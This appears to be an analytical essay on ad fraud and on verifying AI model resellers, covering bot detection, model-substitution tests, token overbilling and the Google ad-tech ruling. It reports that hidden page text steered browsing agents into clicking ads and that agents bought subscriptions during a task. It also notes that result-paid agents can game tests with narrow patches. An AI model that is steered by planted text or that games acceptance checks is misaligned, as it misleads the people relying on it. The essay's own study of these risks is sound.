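DoubleVerify answered in *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* that advertisers do not necessarily pay for an ad shown to a bot, because the company removes such views from the billable count after the ad has run. It reviewed all 115 examples that Adalytics had cited. It found no sign that its measurement had been in place in 62 of them, and another 10 were too old for its records. It had identified the bot in all of the remaining 43. DoubleVerify also objected that Adalytics had presented the study as one about declared bots, when over 90% of the examples involved URLScan.

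That last objection is fair, since AdExchanger had to correct its first article, which said that URLScan declares itself. DoubleVerify also has good grounds for filtering after the ad has run. The Media Rating Council requires such filtering and advises caution about blocking in advance, because a bot's operator can learn from each block what gave the bot away. Google gave AdExchanger the same reason for sometimes letting an ad run.

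DoubleVerify's claim to have caught everything is weaker, because it checked its own records and because 43 examples chosen by someone else can't show how often it misses bots. Removing a view from a count also doesn't mean the advertiser was refunded. Adalytics wrote that some advertisers' log files and invoices suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. The Media Rating Council can't settle whether they did, because it has no insight into billing.

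DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, which argued in its defence that the study covers only filtering before the bid and never implies that DoubleVerify's customers paid for the ads in question (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*). In April 2026 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including the defamation and false advertising claims (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). At this stage the judge had to decide only whether DoubleVerify's allegations were plausible, so the ruling doesn't settle who is right. Comparing the bots' own records with the advertisers' final invoices, including refunds, would bring us much closer to an answer.

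### What a rate of 0.1% can show

Invalid traffic accounted for 0.1% of ad spending by members of the US Association of National Advertisers in the second quarter of 2026, according to the association's quarterly benchmark (ANA, 2026). At first sight, that makes Adalytics' findings look trivial.

A detector can only count the fake views that it recognises. If it catches a known share of them and never flags a genuine view, dividing the measured rate by that share gives the true rate. IAS's tool caught 23% with URLScan, and at that share a measured rate of 0.1% would mean a true rate of 0.43%. In 2016 the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought bot traffic for a website he had set up, and IAS caught 17% of it, which would give a true rate of about 0.6%. Both rates are still small, so the published misses alone don't show that the benchmark is badly wrong.

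The benchmark's 0.1% rate may not include traffic designed to beat the detector. If the detector caught only one fake view in a hundred, the true rate would be 10%, and the benchmark would still show 0.1%. The benchmark also separately lists "non-measurable" ad space, which took up 10.4% of spending among the better-performing advertisers and 22.7% among the others. Most of that may be genuine, but if 5% of the larger share were fake, it would add 1.1 percentage points, eleven times the published rate.

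A low rate can therefore mean that there is little fraud, that good filtering removed it before the sale, or that the detector can't see it. Operators can tell these apart by regularly sending known fakes through the system and counting how many get past. Harmless crawlers are convenient for this test, but they don't behave enough like software built to deceive, so some of the test traffic has to imitate real fraud.

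### Most flagged requests can be genuine

Detectors also make the opposite mistake. Suppose 2% of an AI provider's requests are fake, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of genuine requests. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

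Correctly flagged fakes make up 1.8% of all traffic and wrongly flagged genuine requests make up 4.9%, so nearly three quarters of flagged requests are genuine. A provider that blocked every flagged request would mostly be turning away paying customers, even though the detector catches 90% of fakes. If only 0.1% of all requests were fake, fewer than 2% of flagged requests would be fake.

The share of flagged requests, 6.7%, is also more than three times the true rate of fakes. A provider that knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the 5% false alarm rate and dividing the remaining 1.7% by 0.85, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which gives 2%. The error rates change as fraudsters adapt, so the provider has to keep measuring them.

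Running a second, independent check on the flagged requests makes the flags much more reliable. With the same error rates, 1,620 fakes and 245 genuine requests would remain flagged, so 87% of the flagged requests would be fake. However, 380 of the 2,000 fakes would now get through. The checks also have to use different evidence, because two classifiers that both use how quickly requests arrive will wrongly flag the same fast customers.

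### Fake demand for AI services

Callers normally pay for their own requests to an AI model, so they usually lack Zhukov's motive. They have it when they don't pay for the requests, or when they gain something worth more than the requests cost.

A shop with a free chatbot pays for every question a visitor types, so a competitor, or anyone who wants free use of the model behind it, can run up the shop's bill. People can do the same to other companies with stolen API keys or free trial credits. When a company ranks employees by how much AI they use, they can run up its bill too, for example by leaving an agent running all night to raise their rank. This practice became known as "tokenmaxxing" in 2026.

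Public rankings give developers a reason to pay for fake use of their own apps and models. OpenRouter ranks both by token count, and cached tokens are cheap. The 1.5 trillion tokens that Hermes Agent used in a week would cost $300,000 if they were all cached and billed at Claude Sonnet 5's price of $0.20 per million. On a model at a tenth of that price they would cost $30,000, which a start-up looking for investors might consider cheap publicity. A company that sent the requests to its own model would get most of the money back. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has done this on OpenRouter. A ranking by spending would be harder to inflate, though a company could still do it by buying from itself.

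Payments between agents are easier to fake. x402, a protocol that Coinbase launched in 2025, lets a program pay for a single web request with a digital currency. One person can own both the paying and the receiving wallet and send the same dollar back and forth, which makes a service look busy and costs only the fees. Traders call this a wash transaction. The payments appear on a public ledger, so an analyst can look for money that returns to its starting point, but has to guess which wallets belong to the same owner. Transaction counts can also mislead without wash trading. A surge in x402 payments in October 2025 came largely from speculators buying a new token called PING, so it is weak evidence of how much agents were buying.

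In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had sent its Claude models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the replies. A filter for worthless requests would have let these queries through, because the companies wanted every answer. A simple limit on each account would probably have missed them too, since the average was only about 670 queries per account. This kind of abuse is better detected by looking for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar prompts arriving at the same times.

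Fraud and honest waste often look the same in request logs. If an agent sends the same request 400 times in an hour, the cause could be a bug, an employee trying to climb a ranking or a thief with a stolen key. A provider can slow the traffic down in all three cases while it finds out who pays and who gains. If the account owner pays and nobody gains, the owner needs a warning and a spending limit. If someone else gains, the provider has to consider a refund, preserve the evidence and perhaps close the account. The Media Rating Council avoids the word "fraud" in its rules because the word implies intent, which measurement can't always establish.

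### Agents that view and click ads

Agents also create worthless requests in advertising, even when no one is committing fraud. An agent that opens a news page to look up a football score can trigger an auction for every ad on the page. If the agent runs in an ordinary browser on its user's computer, ad filters may well count its views as human.

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested how agents respond to ads. They copied an Austrian newspaper's website, filled it with ads and gave ten tasks to agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent tried each task ten times, for 300 runs in all. On tasks that involved subscribing, the agents clicked the "Subscribe" link at the top or the "Order Now" strip at the bottom, but never the side banners.

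Small edits to the page's code changed this. When the team added a real button on top of the side banners, the agents clicked a banner in 19 of 30 runs. When the team added off-screen text, invisible to human visitors, that described the banner as clickable, the agents clicked in 29 of 30. A publisher paid per click could therefore attract agents with a line of hidden text, without running any bots. The agents would be working for real people and clicking from those people's computers, so the usual signs of fraud would be missing.

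Agents can even make purchases. In one task, they had to look for sweepstakes on the site and sign up for any they found. The only one required a paid subscription, which GPT-4o and Claude each bought in all ten runs and Gemini bought in seven. The prompt included made-up card details, which an agent could reasonably read as permission to pay. In two other tasks, where a subscription would have made the work easier but wasn't required, none of the agents bought one. OpenAI's Operator, which the team tested separately, refused to enter sweepstakes. All these models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents behave. The experiment still shows that a purchase doesn't prove that a person wanted the product.

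If advertisers can't tell agents from people, honest publishers suffer too. The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970 for used cars, where buyers who can't spot a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only an average price for any car. Agent views would be "attention lemons". Suppose a thousand human views are worth $10 to an advertiser and a thousand agent views are worth nothing. If 20% of views come from agents, the advertiser should pay at most $8 for a mixed thousand. A publisher with only human readers also gets at most $8, and if it needs $9 to cover its costs, it will stop selling ads this way. Agents then make up a larger share of the remaining views, so the price falls again and more publishers leave.

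The example exaggerates by treating agent views as worthless, since an agent shopping for its principal may be the visitor an advertiser wants. Advertisers can also avoid much of the problem by paying per sale instead of per view. Given the sweepstake experiment, though, they might want to pay only after the principal has seen the card statement and decided to keep the subscription.

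## Checking that buyers get the model and the work they pay for

Most buyers of AI models pay per token, so they pay even for worthless replies, whereas an advertiser that pays per sale leaves the cost of worthless views with the ad seller. Paying per token also lets a dishonest seller earn more by delivering less than the buyer paid for.

### How sellers gain from payment by volume

The most obvious way to cheat is to serve a cheap model under an expensive one's name. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 prices as $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Input prices differ by the same factor of 20, so a reseller that answered Sol requests with Luna would cut its costs by about 95%.

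Sellers can also overstate the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. If a model produces a word as one token and the seller reports three, the buyer still sees the same word.

Reasoning tokens are even harder to check. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and sellers bill for these steps but often hide the text. According to *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so most of an output bill can be for text the buyer never sees. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that even a seller that counts tokens honestly has a reason to choose the amount of reasoning based on its own profit. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes a further risk with services that run whole agents, "call inflation", where the number of calls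 drives up the bill.

A person who keeps getting bad answers will probably complain or go elsewhere, but an agent may treat a bad answer as an ordinary failure and try again, and the seller gets paid again.

None of this shows that sellers actually cheat. Most of the evidence on whether they do concerns resellers, which are routers that buy access to models and resell it at their own prices. Studies call them relays or gateways, or shadow APIs if they get around the model maker's regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests.

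### Testing for a substitute

Buyers can't confirm which model they are getting by asking it for its name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that other companies' models usually claimed to be Meta's Llama when given a hidden instruction to do so.

A better test relies on models' habits. A model that has to pick a number at random will favour some numbers, and different models have different favourites. Miao and colleagues turn this into a test that any buyer can run:

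1. Write five short prompts that each ask for a choice from a fixed list, such as letters, numbers or colours.
2. Send each prompt 1,000 times to a trusted reference, normally the model maker's own API, and count the answers. These counts can serve for many later tests.
3. Send each prompt 50 times to the reseller with the same settings and count again. Answers that aren't on the list get their own category.
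4. For each prompt, calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sources behaved identically.
5. Combine the five p-values into one, and flag the reseller if the result is 0.05 or lower.

Suppose one prompt asks for a colour and the (invented) counts are as follows.

| | Blue | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reseller | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
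| Expected from the reseller | 34.3 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 50 |

The expected counts come from pooling the answers of both sources. The test takes the gap between each actual and expected count, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results for both sources. This sum, Pearson's chi-squared statistic, is 19.9 here. With three options, chance alone would produce a sum that large about once in 20,000 tests.

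The other four prompts may reveal nothing, so the method for combining the p-values has to preserve one strong result even when the rest are weak. Miao and colleagues average tan[π(½ − p)] over the prompts, where p is each prompt's p-value, to get a number T. The combined p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. They treat any p-value below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If the colour prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the others have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005, compared with 0.4 for a plain average, and the buyer flags the reseller.

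The team tried the test on 16 models, substituting each model for each of the others. The test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for the four models the team examined most closely. A test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reference counts cost at most another $0.96, so a buyer could easily afford to test every week.

The approach goes back to *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compared longer texts. Models continued 25 passages from Wikipedia, and the test counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. If the seller serves the genuine model, a text from the seller and a text from the reference should match at about as many positions as two texts from the same source. With ten continuations per passage, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of modification, including compression, which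 makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

A buyer with its own copy of the model can use more information to check the seller's replies. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of how highly the buyer's copy ranks the tokens in a reply. The test requires the model's internal probabilities, so it suits open models better than closed models such as Claude or GPT.

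### Missed substitutes and false alarms

Compressed models are hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's full version from a compressed one by their text, and the classifiers did no better than chance. In the same study, Gao and colleagues' test detected fewer than 20% of compressed versions of the smaller models. That is far below the original 77.4%, so a buyer should measure the test's detection rate for its own model before relying on a passing result.

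A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, test resellers with 25 questions that the genuine model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. In simulations, they replaced a quarter of Claude Opus 5's answers with answers from the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and the test detected the swap every time. When they replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with GPT-6 Luna's, the test detected it only 4% of the time, and when they replaced half, it still missed more than a fifth of cases. These detection rates are probably optimistic, because the team chose the questions using the same substitute models.

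The hardest problem is that a reseller may recognise the test. Few customers ask for a random colour 50 times, so a reseller could send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses obscure factual questions, which look more ordinary and are easy to replace. It keeps the questions that the genuine model answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. A consistent mistake is useful because another model is unlikely to make it. *KBF* measures how often the genuine model contradicts its own earlier answers, and flags a reseller whose answers contradict them significantly more often.

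This method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense for a reseller, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. If a reseller substitutes another model on only some requests, the method has a 95% chance of detecting this once the share reaches 15% to 34% for a budget model, or 22% to 55% for a model of similar quality. Buyers could disguise their tests further by mixing in requests from their own past work.

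False alarms usually come from changed settings. Miao and colleagues tested genuine models with altered instructions or sampling settings. When they asked DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, it passed at most 1% of the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% after minor changes, such as a neutral opening instruction. A reseller that adds a harmless instruction to every request could therefore appear fraudulent when selling one model but not another.

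The same problem may explain why studies disagree about Gao and colleagues' test. Fang and colleagues report that it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials with genuine models under varied instructions and settings, although they were comparing it with their own method. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial in which the test wrongly flagged under 5% of genuine services and missed about 19% of substitutes. The test seems to work reasonably well only when the settings match.

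The same model can also behave differently across providers even when no one has changed its settings or acted dishonestly. Each provider's software for turning the model's raw output into a reply has its own bugs. According to SaaStr, OpenRouter's Chris Clark demonstrated this on stage by sending 213 tool calls to an open model at one provider. He got errors, which disappeared when he switched to another provider of the same model. Clark sells a service that routes around such faults, so he benefits from making this point, but the demonstration is easy to repeat.

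A flag is therefore a reason to repeat the test and ask the seller about added instructions. If the difference remains, the buyer can leave without knowing the cause, but would need much better evidence to accuse the seller of fraud.

### What audits of resellers found

Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular shadow APIs, using a tool that identifies a model from its replies to a set of prompts. At first sight, their results resemble those of the other audits.

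| Audit | What it tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama models at nine providers, 2024 | 11 of 31 services |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three shadow APIs, late 2025 | 11 of 24 services |
| Fang and colleagues | Six resellers, 2026 | 7 of 28 services |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers, 2026, first round | 9 of 20 resellers |

The audits show that differences from the genuine service are common enough to make testing worthwhile, but not that a quarter to a half of all resellers cheat. None of the teams drew a random sample, their tests differ, and a flag can have an innocent cause. Zhang and colleagues also left out routers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter.

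In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers from OpenAI's own API. At nine resellers that claimed to offer GPT-5, the share it recognised ranged from 97% down to 13%. Changed settings might explain a moderate drop, but a drop to 13% more likely means that the reseller was serving a different model.

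Identifying the substitute model is less reliable than detecting a substitution. Zhang and colleagues' tool matched the "GPT-5" offered by two shadow APIs to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet the APIs' accuracy on a hard mathematics contest was only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5's. A model that small is very unlikely to come so close, so the tool probably misidentified the model, even if it correctly detected a change.

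Buyers also need to test the quality of the work, because a service can pass an identity check and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked genuine at all three shadow APIs, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% at Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Price is a weak guide to whether buyers get what they pay for. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of ten that didn't, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Fang and colleagues examined seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. They flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy across 24 services, but that sample is too small to rule one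 out. A steep discount is a good reason to test a service early, but expensive services need testing too.

A single test result can also go out of date. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. At one reseller that charged the official price, the model sold as "GPT-6 Astra" matched the original in the first round, but in the second its output sometimes included the claim that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded.

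### Checking the token count

Input tokens are the easiest to check, because the buyer can send the same request to the reseller and to the model's maker. When Wu and colleagues did this with a short question, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens and three resellers reported about 4,400. Five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens on identical requests. These resellers may have added long instructions or changed the count, and a buyer can't tell which. Only one of the five gave access to account balances, and it charged for the extra tokens.

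Such additions are most expensive for agents, because they recur with every request. At Claude Sonnet 5's price for cached tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 1.2 cents per request, or 37 cents over the 31 requests of the Astropy repair.

Buyers should also compare the invoice with the price list. Of the ten resellers that Lin and colleagues tested with GPT-4o, eight charged what their prices and reported token counts implied, and two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. But this check would miss a seller that inflates the token count, because it relies on the seller's own count. A seller with very high prices would also pass. One of the eight charged $10.14 for a workload that cost $2.27 at OpenAI.

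Seven of the ten also showed no cached tokens in this comparison, apparently because they gave no discount for them. That makes little difference to someone asking single questions, but if 95.7% of an agent's input comes from the cache, as in the developers' records described earlier, losing a 90% discount on cached tokens makes the input about seven times as expensive.

For visible output, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* proposes charging by the character. Buyers can count characters themselves, and splitting a word into more tokens doesn't change the count. The drawback for sellers is that their profit margin would vary from token to token, since a long token costs them no more to produce than a short one.

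Hidden reasoning has no such simple remedy. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating its length from the prompt and the answer. Reasoning length varies so much between tasks that an estimate is better at exposing gross overcharging than a modest markup. *CoIn* proposes a way to verify the token count without revealing the text, and reports a 40.1% chance of detection when a seller forges 10% of the tokens. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no audit that relies on evidence from the seller can guarantee the count. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can prove which model ran, but the seller has to install it.

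A buyer can rerun a fixed set of its own tasks every week and record the reasoning tokens billed for each. A sudden rise could come from fraud or from the maker updating the model. In either case, if the results haven't improved, the buyer is paying more for the same work.

### From price per unit to cost per useful result

Advertising shows how a low unit price can mislead. The ANA benchmark for the second quarter of 2026 counts an impression as useful if it was measurable, came into view, showed no sign of fraud and did not appear on a site made mainly to carry ads.

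| | Lower-performing advertisers | Higher-performing advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per thousand impressions | $6.55 | $7.90 |
| Useful share, implied by the two prices | 47% | 66% |
| Cost per thousand useful impressions | $13.80 | $11.94 |

The lower-performing group paid 17% less per impression but 16% more per useful impression, where "useful" means only that someone had a chance to see the ad. Some gap between the groups is inevitable because the benchmark sorts advertisers by how well they did, and the size of the gap changes a lot. In the first quarter, the lower-performing group paid $19.04 for useful impressions and the higher-performing group paid $7.46, according to ANA (2026). The higher-performing group also paid less per impression that quarter. A buyer who compared only the price per impression would therefore have chosen the better deal in the first quarter but the worse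 one in the next.

For AI models, the corresponding figure is the cost per accepted result:

(price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking an attempt) ÷ acceptance rate

The checking cost is inside the brackets because the buyer also has to check the attempts that fail. The table applies the formula to two invented models and to a seller that secretly serves model A to customers who pay for model B.

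| | Model A | Model B | A sold as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Tokens per attempt | 600,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.90 | $1.80 |
| Checking cost per attempt | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| Cost per accepted result | $2.75 | $1.87 | $5.75 |

Model B costs three times as much per token as Model A but about a third less per accepted result. Model A would need an acceptance rate of 59% to match that cost per result. If checking were free, 50% would be enough, so cheap models suit work that a program can test.

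The last column shows how a dishonest seller gains from an agent that keeps retrying. A seller that delivers model B as promised collects $1.20 in token charges per accepted result. If it served model A instead, it would collect $4.50, because the worse model uses more tokens and fails more often. The buyer can see its acceptance rate fall in its own records, without a reference model, although harder tasks would also lower the rate.

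The formula holds only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Some tasks will fail every time, so the agent needs a limit on retries. The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes in accepted results. If 5% of those results contain a mistake that costs $20 to repair, each accepted result costs $1 more on average. The buyer has to estimate the acceptance rate by trying both models on its own tasks. A hundred tasks are plenty to tell a 40% rate from a 75% rate, but far too few to tell 70% from 75%.

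### Agents that take the first offer

Comparing costs helps only if the buyer does it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source project from Microsoft, simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, sometimes negotiate with them, and pay. Because the customers and businesses are invented, researchers can calculate how good a purchase was for the customer. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received instead of waiting for better ones.

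In such a market, a seller gains more from answering quickly than from improving its product. A reseller could win business with a small, fast model, while a careful competitor that took a few seconds longer would lose the sale before anyone compared the two. Newer models may wait longer for competing offers than those of 2025 did, so a company should test its own buying agent, for example by presenting the same offers in a different order and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

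In an ad auction, arriving first gives a bid no advantage over others that meet the deadline. Buyers of AI services can get the same effect by having ordinary software collect the offers, shuffle them and rank them by expected cost per accepted result. The agent then doesn't have to decide whether to wait for more offers.

### Paying per token or per result

A buyer can also pay for results instead of tokens. Suppose it pays $2 for each accepted bug fix, and the token prices in the last table are the seller's own costs. An accepted fix then costs the seller $1.20 with model B and $1.50 with model A. The seller earns more by using the better model, and it has no reason to pad the reasoning or inflate the token count, because it would pay for any extra tokens itself.

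A seller paid by result profits from anything that passes the check, even if the work is bad. A coding agent can write a patch that handles only the exact cases in the tests. If a seller charges for each customer service conversation its agent "resolves", a customer who gives up in frustration may count as a success. Sellers can also split one job into several billable results, or turn down the hard jobs and leave them to the buyer. Click fraud exploits payment per click in much the same way.

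Buyers can make it harder to fake work by keeping some tests secret and holding back payment until the result has been in use for a while. They can also recheck a random sample of results. If a buyer rechecks one result in twenty and always recognises a fake, a penalty of twenty times the price makes faking unprofitable. The seller shouldn't run the acceptance check itself, for the same reason it shouldn't be the only one counting tokens.

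Buyers can cheat too, by rejecting good work and using it anyway. A contract therefore needs an agreed acceptance test or a third party to settle disputes. Either is manageable for a bug fix but much harder for a market analysis, whose quality may not become clear for a year. For such work, paying per token with a firm spending limit may still be better. *Test-Time Compute Games* suggests a compromise modelled on procurement auctions, in which sellers compete on both quality and price and a scoring rule determines the winner. The buyer would still have to verify that the winner delivered the promised quality.

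## Knowing which intermediaries handle a request

When a reseller fails a model test, the buyer knows that something changed between its agent and the model's maker, but not which company changed it. The request may have passed through an agent platform, a router and a cloud company, and the buyer may have a contract with only one of them. Model tests also miss much of what an intermediary can do, such as copying every prompt or adding a fee, because neither changes the model.

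### What intermediaries can do, and why companies use them

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes what a router does with each request. The customer's agent sends the request with a key that the router issued. The router checks the key, picks one of its own accounts at a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, passes the reply back and records the tokens. The router has the plain text because the link from agent to router and the link from router to provider are encrypted separately.

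Even a router that handled only the last of the 31 requests in the Astropy repair could have read the bug report, the code the agent had opened and the results of its tests.

A router can also change what it passes on. A false reply from a chatbot may mislead someone, but an agent acts on a false tool call immediately. A coding agent's tools can run commands and install software on the developer's machine, so an altered command runs with the same permissions as one the developer typed. Less dramatically, an intermediary can send requests to a cheaper provider, raise the price or steer business towards a company it owns.

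Companies still have good reasons to use routers. A router can switch providers when one fails and send easy tasks to cheap models. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*, the finance software company Ramp says its internal router cuts AI costs by more than 25%. Advertising intermediaries are similarly useful to small publishers, which could not negotiate with thousands of advertisers themselves.

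Chains of intermediaries grow because the company that adds one gets the benefit, while others bear much of the cost. A publisher that signs up with one more selling platform may get a few more bids. That platform may resell ad space from other platforms to have more to offer. Each company takes a percentage, so none gains by leaving the chain.

Adding an intermediary is even easier with AI models. An agent can switch to a router by changing one web address in its settings, and anyone can set up a router with free software. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of one such package, New API. Many are probably repeat downloads, so the figure is a poor estimate of the number of routers in business.

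### How advertisers check a chain of sellers

The ad industry has three records for checking who is selling a publisher's space.

| Record | Who writes it | What it declares |
|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | The publisher, in a public file on its website | Which platforms may sell its space, the account number at each, and whether the publisher controls the account ("direct") or a reseller does |
| sellers.json | The selling platform, in a public file | Who holds each account, and whether the holder is a publisher, an intermediary or both |
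| Supply-chain record | Each seller that passes on a bid request, by adding an entry | The platform and account number at each step, and whether the list goes all the way back to the publisher |

Suppose a newspaper, the Harbour Gazette, sells space through a reseller called Northlink, which offers it on an exchange called BidPort (all three are invented). BidPort sends a bid request whose supply-chain record has two entries, account 77 at Northlink and account 501 at BidPort. A buying platform can check the chain as follows:

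1. The Gazette's ads.txt should list account 77 at Northlink as direct and account 501 at BidPort as a reseller's.
2. Northlink's sellers.json should name the Gazette as the publisher that holds account 77.
3. BidPort's sellers.json should name Northlink as the intermediary that holds account 501.
4. The supply-chain record should be marked complete, and its last entry should match BidPort, which sent the request.

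If Northlink had no permission to sell the Gazette's space, the first check would fail. If there were another reseller between Northlink and BidPort, account 501 would probably belong to that reseller, and the third check would fail.

These checks work well against simple impersonation. The New York Times would never have listed Methbot's accounts in an ads.txt file, but the industry only introduced the file in 2017, after Methbot. The checks also only help if someone acts on the results. NewsJunkie's sellers kept sending bid requests even though most lacked the app owner's authorisation.

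False or incomplete files can make the checks fail. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) lists at least eight kinds of misrepresentation. For example, a platform may assign one account number to several publishers, or a publisher may authorise a reseller that has no sellers.json file, so the buyer has nothing to compare. Some of these errors are probably careless, since publishers have little reason to tidy up old entries.

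A more serious problem is dark pooling. Pooling means that several sites sell through one account, which is normal for a company that owns ten newspapers. In dark pooling the sites are unrelated, and a site that most advertisers would avoid sells its space alongside a reputable one. The owner of a hoax-news site might copy the Gazette's ads.txt entries into its own file. If Northlink then lets the hoax site sell through account 77, the first check passes, because the hoax site's ads.txt also lists that account. The second check should fail, because Northlink lists the account under the Gazette's name. But the buyer will miss the mismatch if it skips this check, or if Northlink keeps the account holder's name confidential, which the standard allows.

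Northlink may not look very hard. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) points out that ad networks have little incentive to prevent dark pooling, because preventing it would reduce the ad space they trade.

Buyers can search for pools by grouping a month of bid requests by account number and listing the sites under each. If forty sites share an account and an owner, they are probably a newspaper group. If the sites have nothing else in common, the buyer should ask the platform why they share an account, and stop buying from it until it gives a good answer.

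Even accurate files don't show what each company charged or how it chose the winning bid. A buyer or publisher could know every company in the chain without knowing that one of them was favouring itself.

### Google on both sides of the auction

Google has long supplied several parts of the same chain: an ad server for publishers (DoubleClick for Publishers, or DFP), an ad exchange (AdX) and a buying tool for advertisers (Google Ads, formerly AdWords). In April 2025, Leonie Brinkema, a US federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and for exchanges that sell display ads on the open web. She also found that it had illegally tied DFP to AdX.

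A law firm's summary, Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), explains the findings. DFP had 91% of the worldwide market and AdX an estimated 55% to 65% of its own. Publishers could get real-time bids from AdX only if they also used DFP. Three policies then put other exchanges at a disadvantage, as these invented prices show:

- **First Look** let AdX win before the publisher's system considered bids from other exchanges. An AdX bid of $3 could win even if a rival would have offered $5.
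- **Last Look** let AdX adjust its bid after learning the best rival bid, while everyone else bid blind. If the rival offered $5, an AdX buyer willing to pay $8 could win for slightly more than $5.
- **Unified Pricing** stopped publishers that used DFP from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, which would have been an obvious way to push back.

The judge also found that Google could keep taking 20% of each AdX transaction while other exchanges lowered their prices (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). No ads.txt file would have revealed any of this, because Google was authorised to sell the space.

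Google argued that tying the products together reduced fraud, malware and delays, but the judge considered this a pretext. She rejected the claim that Google had also monopolised "advertiser ad networks", because the government hadn't shown that these formed a separate market. She also found nothing anticompetitive in Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld, which had brought it into the business.

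The ruling therefore doesn't make it illegal for one company to work for both sides. The judge wrote that an unfair auction "might have been a permissible design choice" for a company without monopoly power. A router that quietly favours its owner's models may likewise not break antitrust law, so its customers have to check for this bias themselves.

Some of the best-known accusations against Google come from other cases. Texas and several other states sued in 2020 over what they called secret bidding programmes. They allege that in one, Project Bernanke, Google paid publishers less than it charged advertisers and used the difference to help customers of its own buying tool win other auctions. Google disputes the states' case, and none of the findings described above depends on it. Publishers are also seeking damages over AdX in New York, where Judge Kevin Castel has allowed jury trials to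 go ahead. The $3.2 billion in the headline of Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) is the amount the plaintiffs are seeking, and no court has awarded it.

When Brinkema decided in September 2026 what Google must change, she refused to order the sale of AdX or either of two measures that would have loosened Google's control of DFP. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, reports several of her reasons: a break-up would be complex, the government had not lined up a buyer, and AI might disrupt open-web advertising anyway.

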